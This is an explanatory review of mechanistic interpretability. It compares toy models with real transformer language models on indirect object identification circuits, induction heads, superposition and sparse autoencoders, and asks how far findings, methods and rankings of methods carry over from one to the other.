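# Toy models, real transformer language models, and the test beds between them

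## Toy models, real language models, and what it means for a result to carry over

Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail that a person could follow the steps. Researchers in the field study both toy models and real language models. Toy models are networks or data generators small and simple enough for a person to understand completely, and most are built for a single synthetic task. Real language models are transformers (the architecture behind ChatGPT and its rivals) pretrained on large amounts of natural text for general use. Nobody understands a real language model completely. Many of the field's ideas about real models began in toy models, and some hold up better in real models than others.

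Indirect object identification (IOI) illustrates the distance between toy models and real language models. The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this, and they reported a mechanism of 26 attention heads in 7 classes. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a tiny transformer only on a symbolic version of the task, and it reached perfect accuracy with two heads in a single layer.

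### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes all later computation as passing through a shared channel called the residual stream, which holds one vector at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of the earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

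Attention layers and MLP layers write to the residual stream. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one token position to another. One pair of matrices determines which positions a head attends to, and another pair determines what it copies from them. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer acts on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions.

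### Two circuits for one task

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked for one in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's activation with its value on a prompt with three unrelated names, let the change travel only along chosen paths, and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. They then repeated the procedure on the components that fed into the heads they had found.

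The mechanism they found works roughly as follows. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first one and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads, which usually continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, supply the same signal using input from heads that copy information from the previous token. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence and make later heads attend less to "John". Three name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two other heads make the correct answer less likely, for reasons the team could only guess at. Eight backup heads take over the copying if someone disables the name movers.

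Disabling a component in this way is called ablation. The researcher removes the component's contribution, or replaces it with an average or with its value on another input, and measures the effect. Setting the contribution to zero is crude, since later layers may depend on its usual value. Wang and colleagues used averages over the three-name prompts, which keep the grammar of the sentence but remove the information about which name repeats. Ablating all three name movers reduced the preference for "Mary" by only 5%, which exposed the backup heads.

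The usual first measure of a circuit like the 26-head one is faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" by 3.56 logits on average. Ablating the heads outside the circuit changes this margin by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of it. A good faithfulness score can mislead, however. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the answer, came within 0.1 of the full model but stopped tracking it when the team ablated the same random heads in both. The 26-head circuit passed that test but failed a harder one, in which a greedy search for the most damaging sets of heads found some that drove circuit and model as much as 3.09 logits apart. The team also left the MLP layers unexplained, although the model cannot do the task when all of them after the first are removed.

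Still, the account correctly predicts an effect of changing the prompt. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should make "John" outscore "Mary" more often. Adding one raises the share of prompts on which this happens from 0.7% to 23.4%.

Adhikari's network could not even take such a prompt as input. Its vocabulary consists of six names and two markers, its residual stream has 8 dimensions, and it has no MLP layers and no normalisation. A training sequence runs: start marker, John, Mary, Mary, middle marker, and then the answer, John. Only 60 such sequences exist (6 × 5 pairs of names, times 2 orders), and every training batch contained all of them, so "perfect accuracy" describes sequences the network had trained on. With one head, it divided its probability about evenly between the two names. With two, one head writes roughly the sum of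 the vectors for the right and the wrong name, and the other writes roughly the difference. Because heads add their outputs to the residual stream, the wrong name cancels:

$$(\text{right} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{right} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{right}$$

The split is not quite this clean, as Adhikari acknowledges, since the second head also writes a little of the sum.

GPT-2 small and the one-layer network both contain a mechanism that works against the repeated name. In GPT-2 small, however, that mechanism redirects the attention of later heads, and a one-layer network has no later heads. When Adhikari rearranged the small network into two layers of one head each, training produced a different circuit, in which the second head depends heavily on the first head's output.

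Adhikari suggests that the circuit in GPT-2 small is so much bigger because a model pretrained on natural text has to serve many tasks at once, which makes its circuits more complicated than any one task requires. This may be right, but the experiment cannot show it, because the task changed along with the training. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates with varied names, places and objects. They also proposed a different explanation for the backup heads, which is that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, might encourage the model to develop spares. Neither paper tests either explanation directly. It is also unclear how far the larger circuit carries over to other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of these heads did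 not attend to the two names at all.

GPT-2 small performs the task imperfectly, and its score depends on the measure. It gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of the 2022 prompts, but the average probability of "Mary" is only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations (2026)*, which uses the same model and task to study failures, reports 79.7% accuracy. Stricter scoring or different prompts would explain the gap.

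### Features, superposition and the tools for finding them

Attention heads are convenient to analyze because a model has so few of them. But most of what a model represents is in its vectors and neurons, which researchers describe in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as past tense or the presence of a character's name. Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations.

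Most neurons in language models seem to be polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, give the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, when one feature is active, others look slightly active too, which is called interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued that interference does little harm as long as features are sparse, meaning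 seldom active. They showed that small networks trained on synthetic data do represent more features than they have dimensions, with some interference, but wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

If features overlap like this, one needs a way to pull them apart again. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, set out, the reconstruction of an activation **x** is

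$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix gives every dictionary entry a coefficient, TopK keeps the *K* largest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions of the remaining entries. Each dictionary entry is called a latent rather than a feature, because we want to find out whether it matches a feature of the model.

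A transcoder usually has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's *output* from that layer's *input*. It therefore approximates a step of computation, whereas an SAE compresses the result of one.

### What "toy" can mean

The word covers at least three sorts of thing, and they support different conclusions.

Adhikari's model is a small network on a synthetic task that involves no language. It computes something, so it has a circuit, and its residual stream has only 8 dimensions, so a patient person can inspect every weight.

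Other toy models are small networks trained on natural text. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. By then, GPT-3 had 96 layers and alternated attention with MLPs. These small networks are trained on the real statistics of text, including that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". But researchers aren't given a description of the networks' internals, so they know only what reverse engineering has revealed.

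Some test beds use synthetic activations, which are generated without a network. In *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a program decides which of 16,384 invented features fire on a given sample, draws a strength for each, and adds up the corresponding directions in a 768-dimensional space. The sum is treated as a language model activation. An SAE trained on these vectors can be scored against the directions used to build them, but there is no circuit to discover and no layer for a transcoder to imitate.

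Korznikov and colleagues likewise separate synthetic activations from networks with hand-crafted tasks, and they object to both because neither processes natural language. That objection does not apply to the two-layer models of 2021, whose weakness is that they are shallow and lack half of the usual architecture.

### What real language models add

Adhikari's six names are equally common, and seeing one doesn't help predict which others will appear. In natural text, some features are common and a great many are rare. Some tend to occur together, and some are nested, in the way that a golden retriever is a dog and a dog is an animal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built these traits into their generator because correlated and nested features are known to cause problems for SAEs, and because earlier toy experiments often had fewer than ten features, all independent.

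A real language model also learns many tasks at once, since predicting the next token draws on grammar, names, facts and much else. Even quite careful substitutes lack this variety. *InterpBench (2024)*, a set of 86 small transformers trained to contain known circuits (including a simplified IOI circuit), has only one algorithmic circuit per model. In a model that learns many tasks, one component can serve more than one of them, as the induction heads in GPT-2 small do.

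In a deeper model, one component can influence another by more routes, and more components share the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, and just as many neurons in later layers read from it. Scale also makes exhaustive checking infeasible. A full test of the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small would require ablating every subset of its heads, about 67 million subsets even ignoring token positions, so Wang and colleagues had to sample. The leading models of 2022 were already orders of magnitude larger than GPT-2 small.

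The last difference is the absence of ground truth, meaning the features or circuit that a model is known to contain, which can be used to score a method's output. Both IOI networks are natural models, meaning that ordinary gradient descent produced them and nobody imposed a structure on their insides. Inspection can come close to establishing ground truth for the tiny one, but for GPT-2 small there is only indirect evidence of the kind described above, such as faithfulness scores, knockouts, and one or two successful predictions. This is largely why researchers use intermediate test beds, which keep some of the complexity of real language models and some of the checkability of toys.

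### Three claims that need different evidence

A toy result "carries over" if it also holds in real language models. The result may be a finding, a method or a ranking of methods.

A *finding* carries over if the structure or phenomenon seen in the toy model also occurs in the real model. For example, induction heads were first described in two-layer attention-only transformers and also exist in GPT-2 small. Researchers can check this by looking for the structure in the real model and ablating it. The result may still be mixed. The induction heads in the IOI circuit are recognisably the same kind of head, with the same attention pattern, but the circuit uses their output as a pointer to the position of a name, which is a different role from the one researchers first found.

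A *method* carries over if it gives correct answers in both the toy and the real model. For example, an SAE that recovers the planted directions in synthetic activations would also recover the features of a language model. Testing the method on the real model doesn't settle whether it carries over, because the correct answers there are unknown. Success in the toy is also much weaker evidence than failure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test, reasoning that an SAE that fails when features are directions by construction is unlikely to succeed in a language model, where that is only an assumption.

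A *ranking* carries over if the method that does better in the toy also does better in the real model. An example is the claim that transcoders recover a model's true units better than SAEs do, both in a small transparent transformer and in a large opaque one. Korznikov and colleagues have tested the part about the small model. In a five-layer model trained on children's stories, and built so that its neurons can serve as the reference, the transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, against 0.465 for the SAE's. The part about the large model is a separate claim. In one respect it is weaker than the claim about methods, since both techniques could do far worse in a large model and still rank in the same order. But it also requires that whatever gave transcoders the edge in the small model is present in the large one.

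It also requires that researchers can rank the methods in the large model, which is difficult. Since the true features of a language model are unknown, researchers compare SAEs by proxy scores, most of them collected in a suite called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested how well those scores agree with one another. For SAEs of deliberately different designs, the rank correlation between metrics was 0.44. For variants of a single design, the comparison researchers usually need to make, it was 0.08, and on several metrics a different one of four variants scored best in each of three training runs with different random seeds. If the ranking in the real model is unstable, a toy model's ranking can't be checked against it.

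## Induction heads: from two-layer attention-only models to large ones

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in a two-layer toy model in December 2021, and researchers have since tested them extensively in real language models. In March 2022, much the same team proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt, such as a few worked examples, without changing its weights.

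The proposal is that real language models contain induction heads and that these heads do most of the in-context learning. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some way further on, "Mrs" again. An induction head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. More generally, it completes A B ... A with B, whatever A and B happen to be. If we treat each word as one token, the steps are:

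1. In the first layer, a "previous token head" attends from each position to the one before it. At "Dursley", it writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. In the second layer, at the second "Mrs", the induction head compares the current token with these records and finds a match at the position of "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from that position to the current one, which raises its logit.

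One ordinary attention layer can't do this. A head scores each earlier position by comparing a query, computed from the vector at the current position, with a key, computed from the vector at the earlier one. In the first layer, these vectors contain only the tokens themselves and perhaps their positions. If *e* stands for a token's vector and *W* for the matrix that compares queries with keys, the score for attending from "Mrs" to "Dursley" is

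$$e_{\text{Mrs}}^\top\, W\, e_{\text{Dursley}}$$

Nothing here depends on the word before "Dursley", so the score would be the same if the text had said "Mr Dursley". By the second layer, the vector at "Dursley" also includes what the previous token head wrote there, which we can call *P e*<sub>Mrs</sub>. Leaving out the other heads, the score becomes

$$e_{\text{Mrs}}^\top W \left(e_{\text{Dursley}} + P\,e_{\text{Mrs}}\right) = e_{\text{Mrs}}^\top W\, e_{\text{Dursley}} + e_{\text{Mrs}}^\top W P\, e_{\text{Mrs}}$$

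The new term compares the current token with the token *before* the attended one. If training makes this term large when those two tokens match, then at "Mrs" the head attends to whatever followed "Mrs" last time.

Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights of a one-layer attention-only transformer and showed that it amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus a set of "skip-trigrams", which are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Such a model can copy crudely, and 10 of the 12 heads in their model seemed to do this, but only where its learned statistics make the copied token plausible. The rules also interfere with one another. A head that promotes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also promote "keep ... in bay".

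To test their account of the two-layer model, the team fed it random tokens repeated three times, so ordinary statistics about text couldn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The team also checked the weights. If the account is right, the matrices for matching and for copying should both tend to map a token to itself, and so have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored at the positive extreme for both matrices. The team acknowledged that positive eigenvalues don't strictly prove copying, but the two tests together make a strong case for the account in this small model.

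### The 2022 search in larger models

Nobody could trace the weights this way in a model with MLP layers, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined an induction head by its behaviour. When a random sequence of tokens is repeated, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and raise that token's logit. The definition doesn't specify how the head does this. In GPT-2 the team saw signs of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head copies the *position* of the previous "Mrs" and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

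The team followed 34 models through training, from one-layer attention-only networks to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Loss is a penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, so a lower loss on the 500th token means the extra context helped.

In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. For the large models, that is only 1–2% of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change shows up as a bump in the training loss, the only stretch where the loss doesn't fall at a steadily slowing rate. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. On the opening of *Harry Potter*,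 a model that had passed the bump was better at repeated phrases but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Timing alone is weak evidence, since other mechanisms might form in the same window. The models trained on a given dataset also saw the same text in the same order, and the team had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model. So they intervened as well. In one experiment they let every head blend the key at each position *j* with the key at the position before it, in a proportion α that the model learns (σ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1):

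$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

This gives a single layer the information it otherwise lacks. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

The strongest evidence came from ablations, which showed that induction heads produced almost all of the in-context learning in small attention-only models. But Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the large models, where a full set would have taken a lot of compute. They relied instead on examples, such as a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that meets the definition of an induction head and also helps to translate between English, French and German. Another head, given lines of text built from four templates, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same template. They suggested that such heads perform a "fuzzy" form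 of induction, which matches and copies similar things as well as identical ones. They also argued by extrapolation. The measurements looked alike at every size, so if the mechanism changed somewhere between small and large models, none of the measurements detected it.

They graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
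| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "Medium" rating in the bottom right cell seems generous, because the team had no large-model ablations and named a plausible alternative themselves. Larger models have more heads, and some could combine across layers in other ways that also help in-context learning.

### Do real language models have induction heads?

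Large models also have induction heads, and copying depends on them. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) scored every head in 12 pretrained models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction scores were about as high in the large models as in the small ones.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a direct test in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to recall a list from its prompt. After recalling an item, the intact model went on to the next item on the list with probability 0.98. Ablating 50 induction heads reduced this to 0.28, whereas ablating 50 random heads reduced it only to 0.90. Ablating a single head made little difference, so the model evidently has many heads that can support this kind of recall.

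But the circuit around these heads is more elaborate than in the toy model. When the same token has different successors in different contexts, an induction head needs information about the current context to attend to the right one. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) traces this information to earlier "context matching" heads. Ablating just one of them substantially reduced a later induction head's attention to the right successor.

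There is less support for the idea that the same heads do both literal and fuzzy copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy verbatim, from concept induction heads, which work in parallel with them and matter for translation. Olsson and colleagues' 2022 results hinted at this distinction, since the translation head they described scored only 0.20 on their measure of copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally.

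Induction heads, defined by the behaviour first seen in the two-layer model, also appear in larger models, at least up to about 13 billion parameters, the largest size in any of these studies. The exact two-head circuit carries over less reliably.

### Do they account for most in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much the loss falls as a text goes on. Most people use the term to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt measured both, and compared induction heads with another kind of head.

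Function vector (FV) heads carry a representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. They then replace one head's output with its average on unshuffled prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers.

Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model, replacing their outputs with averages, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Ablating FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most. Ablating induction heads also reduced it more than ablating random heads, but largely because the two groups overlap. FV heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, so removing the top tenth of heads by induction score removes many FV heads too.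 When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of FV heads, ablating induction heads had little effect on accuracy, and in models with over a billion parameters the effect was about the same as for random heads. Ablating FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

The comparison is slightly unfair to induction heads. The FV score selects heads because they help with few-shot tasks (although not the tasks used in the final test), whereas the induction score only measures attention patterns on random tokens. The advantage of FV heads is therefore not very surprising, but this difference in scoring can't explain why removing induction heads had so little effect.

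The order was reversed on the 2022 measure, the difference in loss. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced this difference more than ablating FV heads did, though the gap between the two effects narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, neither ablation had a larger effect than ablating random heads, which is strange because the 2022 evidence was strongest in small models.

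Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated these ablations in 3-billion-parameter models that they trained and found the same reversal. They also plotted the damage at each position in the text. In their conventional model, ablating 9% of heads raised the loss on late tokens more when those were FV heads than when they were induction heads. The 2022 measure doesn't show this because it subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so equal damage at both cancels out. In two other models, which reuse layers, induction heads eventually mattered more for late tokens, so their importance seems to depend partly on how a model is built. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once.

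Ablating induction heads in a trained model can't show whether the model needed them during training to develop its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt suspected that it might have. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector (FV) heads around step 16,000, and many FV heads start out as induction heads.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model without rewarding it for copying. The loss excluded every token that completed a pair already seen in the same text, which was 31.7% of the data. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. The abrupt transition disappeared, and only one of the model's 128 heads ever scored above 80% for induction-style attention, against 12 in the ordinary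 model. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, the model averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary one, and FV heads still formed.

When Şahin and colleagues made sure that the correct answer never appeared among the examples, their model did better, by 22.1% to 15.1%. That comparison probably overstates the model's ability. Because all the successful copies are masked, the repeated tokens left in the training loss are mostly ones where copying would have been a mistake, so the model learns to avoid repetition. The model also retained some ability to copy, and the main results come from one training run per condition. The experiment therefore shows that few-shot learning can develop with far weaker induction heads, but leaves open whether it can develop without any.

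The second claim looks wrong as an account of few-shot learning in models with more than about a billion parameters. This was hard to predict from small models. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the two kinds of head matter about equally, and a two-layer attention-only transformer has no obvious alternative to induction. It is less clear how few-shot learning works instead, though one proposal likens it to gradient descent. Induction heads are a more plausible explanation for the improvement in loss over a long text, but Şahin and colleagues found that this measure mostly reflects copying. When they recalculated it on tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared.

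## Superposition: from a small autoencoder to language data

Researchers found induction heads in a small network that processed text. The 2022 toy model of superposition is much further from language, because its input is a list of invented features. It is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The toy model still leads to several predictions about real language models, but the evidence that they hold is stronger for some than for others.

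### The 2022 model

The input **x** has *n* entries, one for each feature. Elhage and colleagues set each entry to zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise drew it at random between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. A matrix *W* compresses the input to *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*. The transpose of the same matrix expands them again, and a bias and a ReLU produce the output:

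$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

Column *W*<sub>i</sub> of the matrix is the direction that represents feature *i* in the smaller space. Written out for a single feature, the output is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is interference from the other features. Training minimises a squared error in which each feature has an importance *I*<sub>i</sub> that the researchers choose:

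$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The network's only parameters are *W* and **b**, so it's easy to see what it has learned. A column of *W* has length near 1 if the network represents the corresponding feature and near 0 if it doesn't. The dot products between columns give the interference between features.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by giving each of the *m* most important features its own dimension and dropping the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as every feature is always active. As sparsity rises, it begins to store extra features, at first by pointing pairs of less important ones in opposite directions. When one member of a pair is active, the other receives a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the overlap causes no error. The two cancel if both are active, but that seldom happens when features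 are sparse. At high enough sparsity, even the most important features share their dimensions with others.

### Five features in two dimensions

One small example network has five features and two dimensions. When the features are dense, it represents the two most important ones at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it represents four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

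Take a regular pentagon with columns of length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others 144° apart, so the overlaps are

$$\cos 72^\circ = 0.309, \qquad \cos 144^\circ = -0.809$$

If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, its two neighbours each receive 0.309 when they should receive 0. A bias of −0.309 reduces them to 0, but it also lowers feature 1 to 0.691. The table shows what the same network does when two features are active.

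| Active features | Values before the ReLU, bias included | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691, 0, −1.118, −1.118, 0 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1, 1, −0.809, −1.927, −0.809 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | −0.118, 0.309, −0.118, −0.809, −0.809 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active together, the autoencoder reconstructs both perfectly, because the interference between them happens to cancel the bias. Two features that aren't neighbours cancel each other out, and the output instead contains the feature between them, which was absent from the input. This happens for five of the ten possible pairs.

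The shortfall when only one feature is active is easier to correct. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks compensate for the bias with columns slightly longer than 1. In this example, a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.447 would restore the output to 1 and keep the neighbours' outputs at zero, but weak activations would still come out too low.

Whether the pentagon helps therefore depends on how often two features are active together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and about 2% have exactly two. If each is active half the time, about 16% of inputs have one active feature and 31% have two, and most of the rest have three or more. In that case, the network does better by representing two features well and leaving out the others.

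In a larger version, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features again formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues wrote that this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

### Which assumptions language breaks

The calculation above assumes that features are independent. If features 1 and 3 tended to appear together, the worst row of the table would be common. Elhage and colleagues tested a few correlated features. Features that were always active together ended up at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't, while features that were never active together ended up opposite each other. But these tests used small groups of features with all-or-nothing correlations, and the correlations in text are far more varied. Most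 of the 2022 experiments also made every feature equally sparse.

The experimenter must also specify how important each feature is to the toy model. In a language model, a feature is important to the extent that it helps predict later tokens, but nobody has a list of the features or their importances.

Finally, the toy network only has to reproduce its input. A language model has to predict the next token, so it must compute most features rather than receive them as input, and it may not need to keep a feature after using it. It also has to fit the connections between features into the same limited space. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this problem weight superposition.

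### Correlated features taken from real text

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, kept the 2022 autoencoder and changed its data. Their set-up, Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS), uses WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. They excluded prepositions and other very common words, kept the 10,000 most frequent words that remained, and grouped the text into chunks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each chunk becomes a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of those words occur in it. They trained the autoencoder on about 1.6 million such lists.

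This gives the data the correlations of real text while keeping the features known, since each feature is the presence of a word and its direction is a column of *W*. SynthSAEBench, which scores sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on correlated features, uses artificial correlations. All words have the same importance in the loss, and the network still only has to reconstruct its input. BOWS therefore mainly tests what happens when features are not independent.

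The main result is that interference can help. In the pentagon, anything a feature adds to the output for an absent neighbour is an error that a bias has to remove. But a chunk that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas". If the two directions overlap, "December" raises the output for "Christmas", which makes that output more accurate on average. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. In their network, the contributions of the twelve months to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so a chunk that mentions every month doesn't produce a false "Christmas".

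"Beatles" is a more extreme case. When it is the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructs it. But on held-out text, the network explains more than half the variance in whether "Beatles" is present, and the same holds for the band members' surnames. In 81% of the held-out chunks that contain "Beatles", the surrounding words improve its reconstruction, so the network is in effect inferring the word from its context. The ReLU and a negative bias, the same devices as in the pentagon, then suppress the word in chunks that only resemble those about the band.

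Sharing directions in this way also takes smaller weights. To store *d* features by the 2022 method, the network needs a column of length about 1 for each, so the squares of its weights add up to about *d*. If it instead uses principal component analysis, projecting the data onto the *m* directions in which it varies most, the squares add up to *m*. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that is a tenth as much. Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, should therefore favour the shared solution, and so should a narrow network. Prieto and colleagues saw both effects. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. With 800 dimensions the clusters weakened, and adding weight decay brought them back.

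Several conclusions from the 2022 model change as a result. Interference is no longer purely harmful, and related features may do best close together. The 2022 paper also reported side-by-side arrangements, but only as a fallback when space ran out. Superposition also no longer requires a nonlinearity to undo it. Prieto and colleagues trained a linear decoder to recover the twelve months from the compressed vector, and it explained 98% of their variance, although no two month directions were at right angles. This is possible because the months' occurrences are so strongly related that a few shared directions capture most of the variation. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition.

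The older account still covers more of the vocabulary. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to a fairly lenient standard (half the variance), while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. Prieto and colleagues don't yet have a theory of when each mechanism dominates. In a small experiment with 12 features correlated in a ring, the network used the shared arrangement below 6 dimensions and opposite pairs from 6 to 10. With 12 dimensions, superposition was unnecessary.

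In BOWS, the directions for the months also form a circle in calendar order, as researchers had already found in language models. This happens because in Wikipedia text January occurs more often with December and February than with August. Prieto and colleagues argue that co-occurrence could explain the circles in language models too. But a network can also build such shapes because a calculation requires them. They showed this with a network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 US cities, such as that Seattle is north-west of Denver. The network laid the cities out as a map, even though no two cities were correlated in the training data. A language model might arrange months in a circle because of how often they occur together, because it calculates with dates, or both. BOWS makes the first explanation plausible, but the study didn't test it inside a language model.

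### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

SAEs supplied much of the early evidence for superposition in real language models, including an influential 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues and a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) credits this line of work with extracting millions of feature directions. Even a large model's residual stream has only tens of thousands of dimensions, so if a modest fraction of these directions are real features, the model represents more features than it has dimensions.

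Superposition predicts this, but the test is weak because researchers choose an SAE's number of latents in advance. An SAE with a million latents can return up to a million directions whatever the model contains, and it may split one feature across several latents. The fact that many of the latents are interpretable is better evidence than their number.

Prieto and colleagues point out that researchers studying how features are arranged in language models found clusters of related features, and circles like that of the months, but not the regular shapes that independent features form in the 2022 toy model. Elhage and colleagues' suspicion about those shapes therefore seems to have been right.

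### Overlap and model width

In the toy model, one can measure superposition from the weights. The squares of the entries of *W* add up to roughly the number of features represented, and dividing this sum by *m* gives the number of features per dimension. Nobody has the equivalent matrix for a language model's features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes using SAEs to measure superposition, but the result depends on how good the SAE is.

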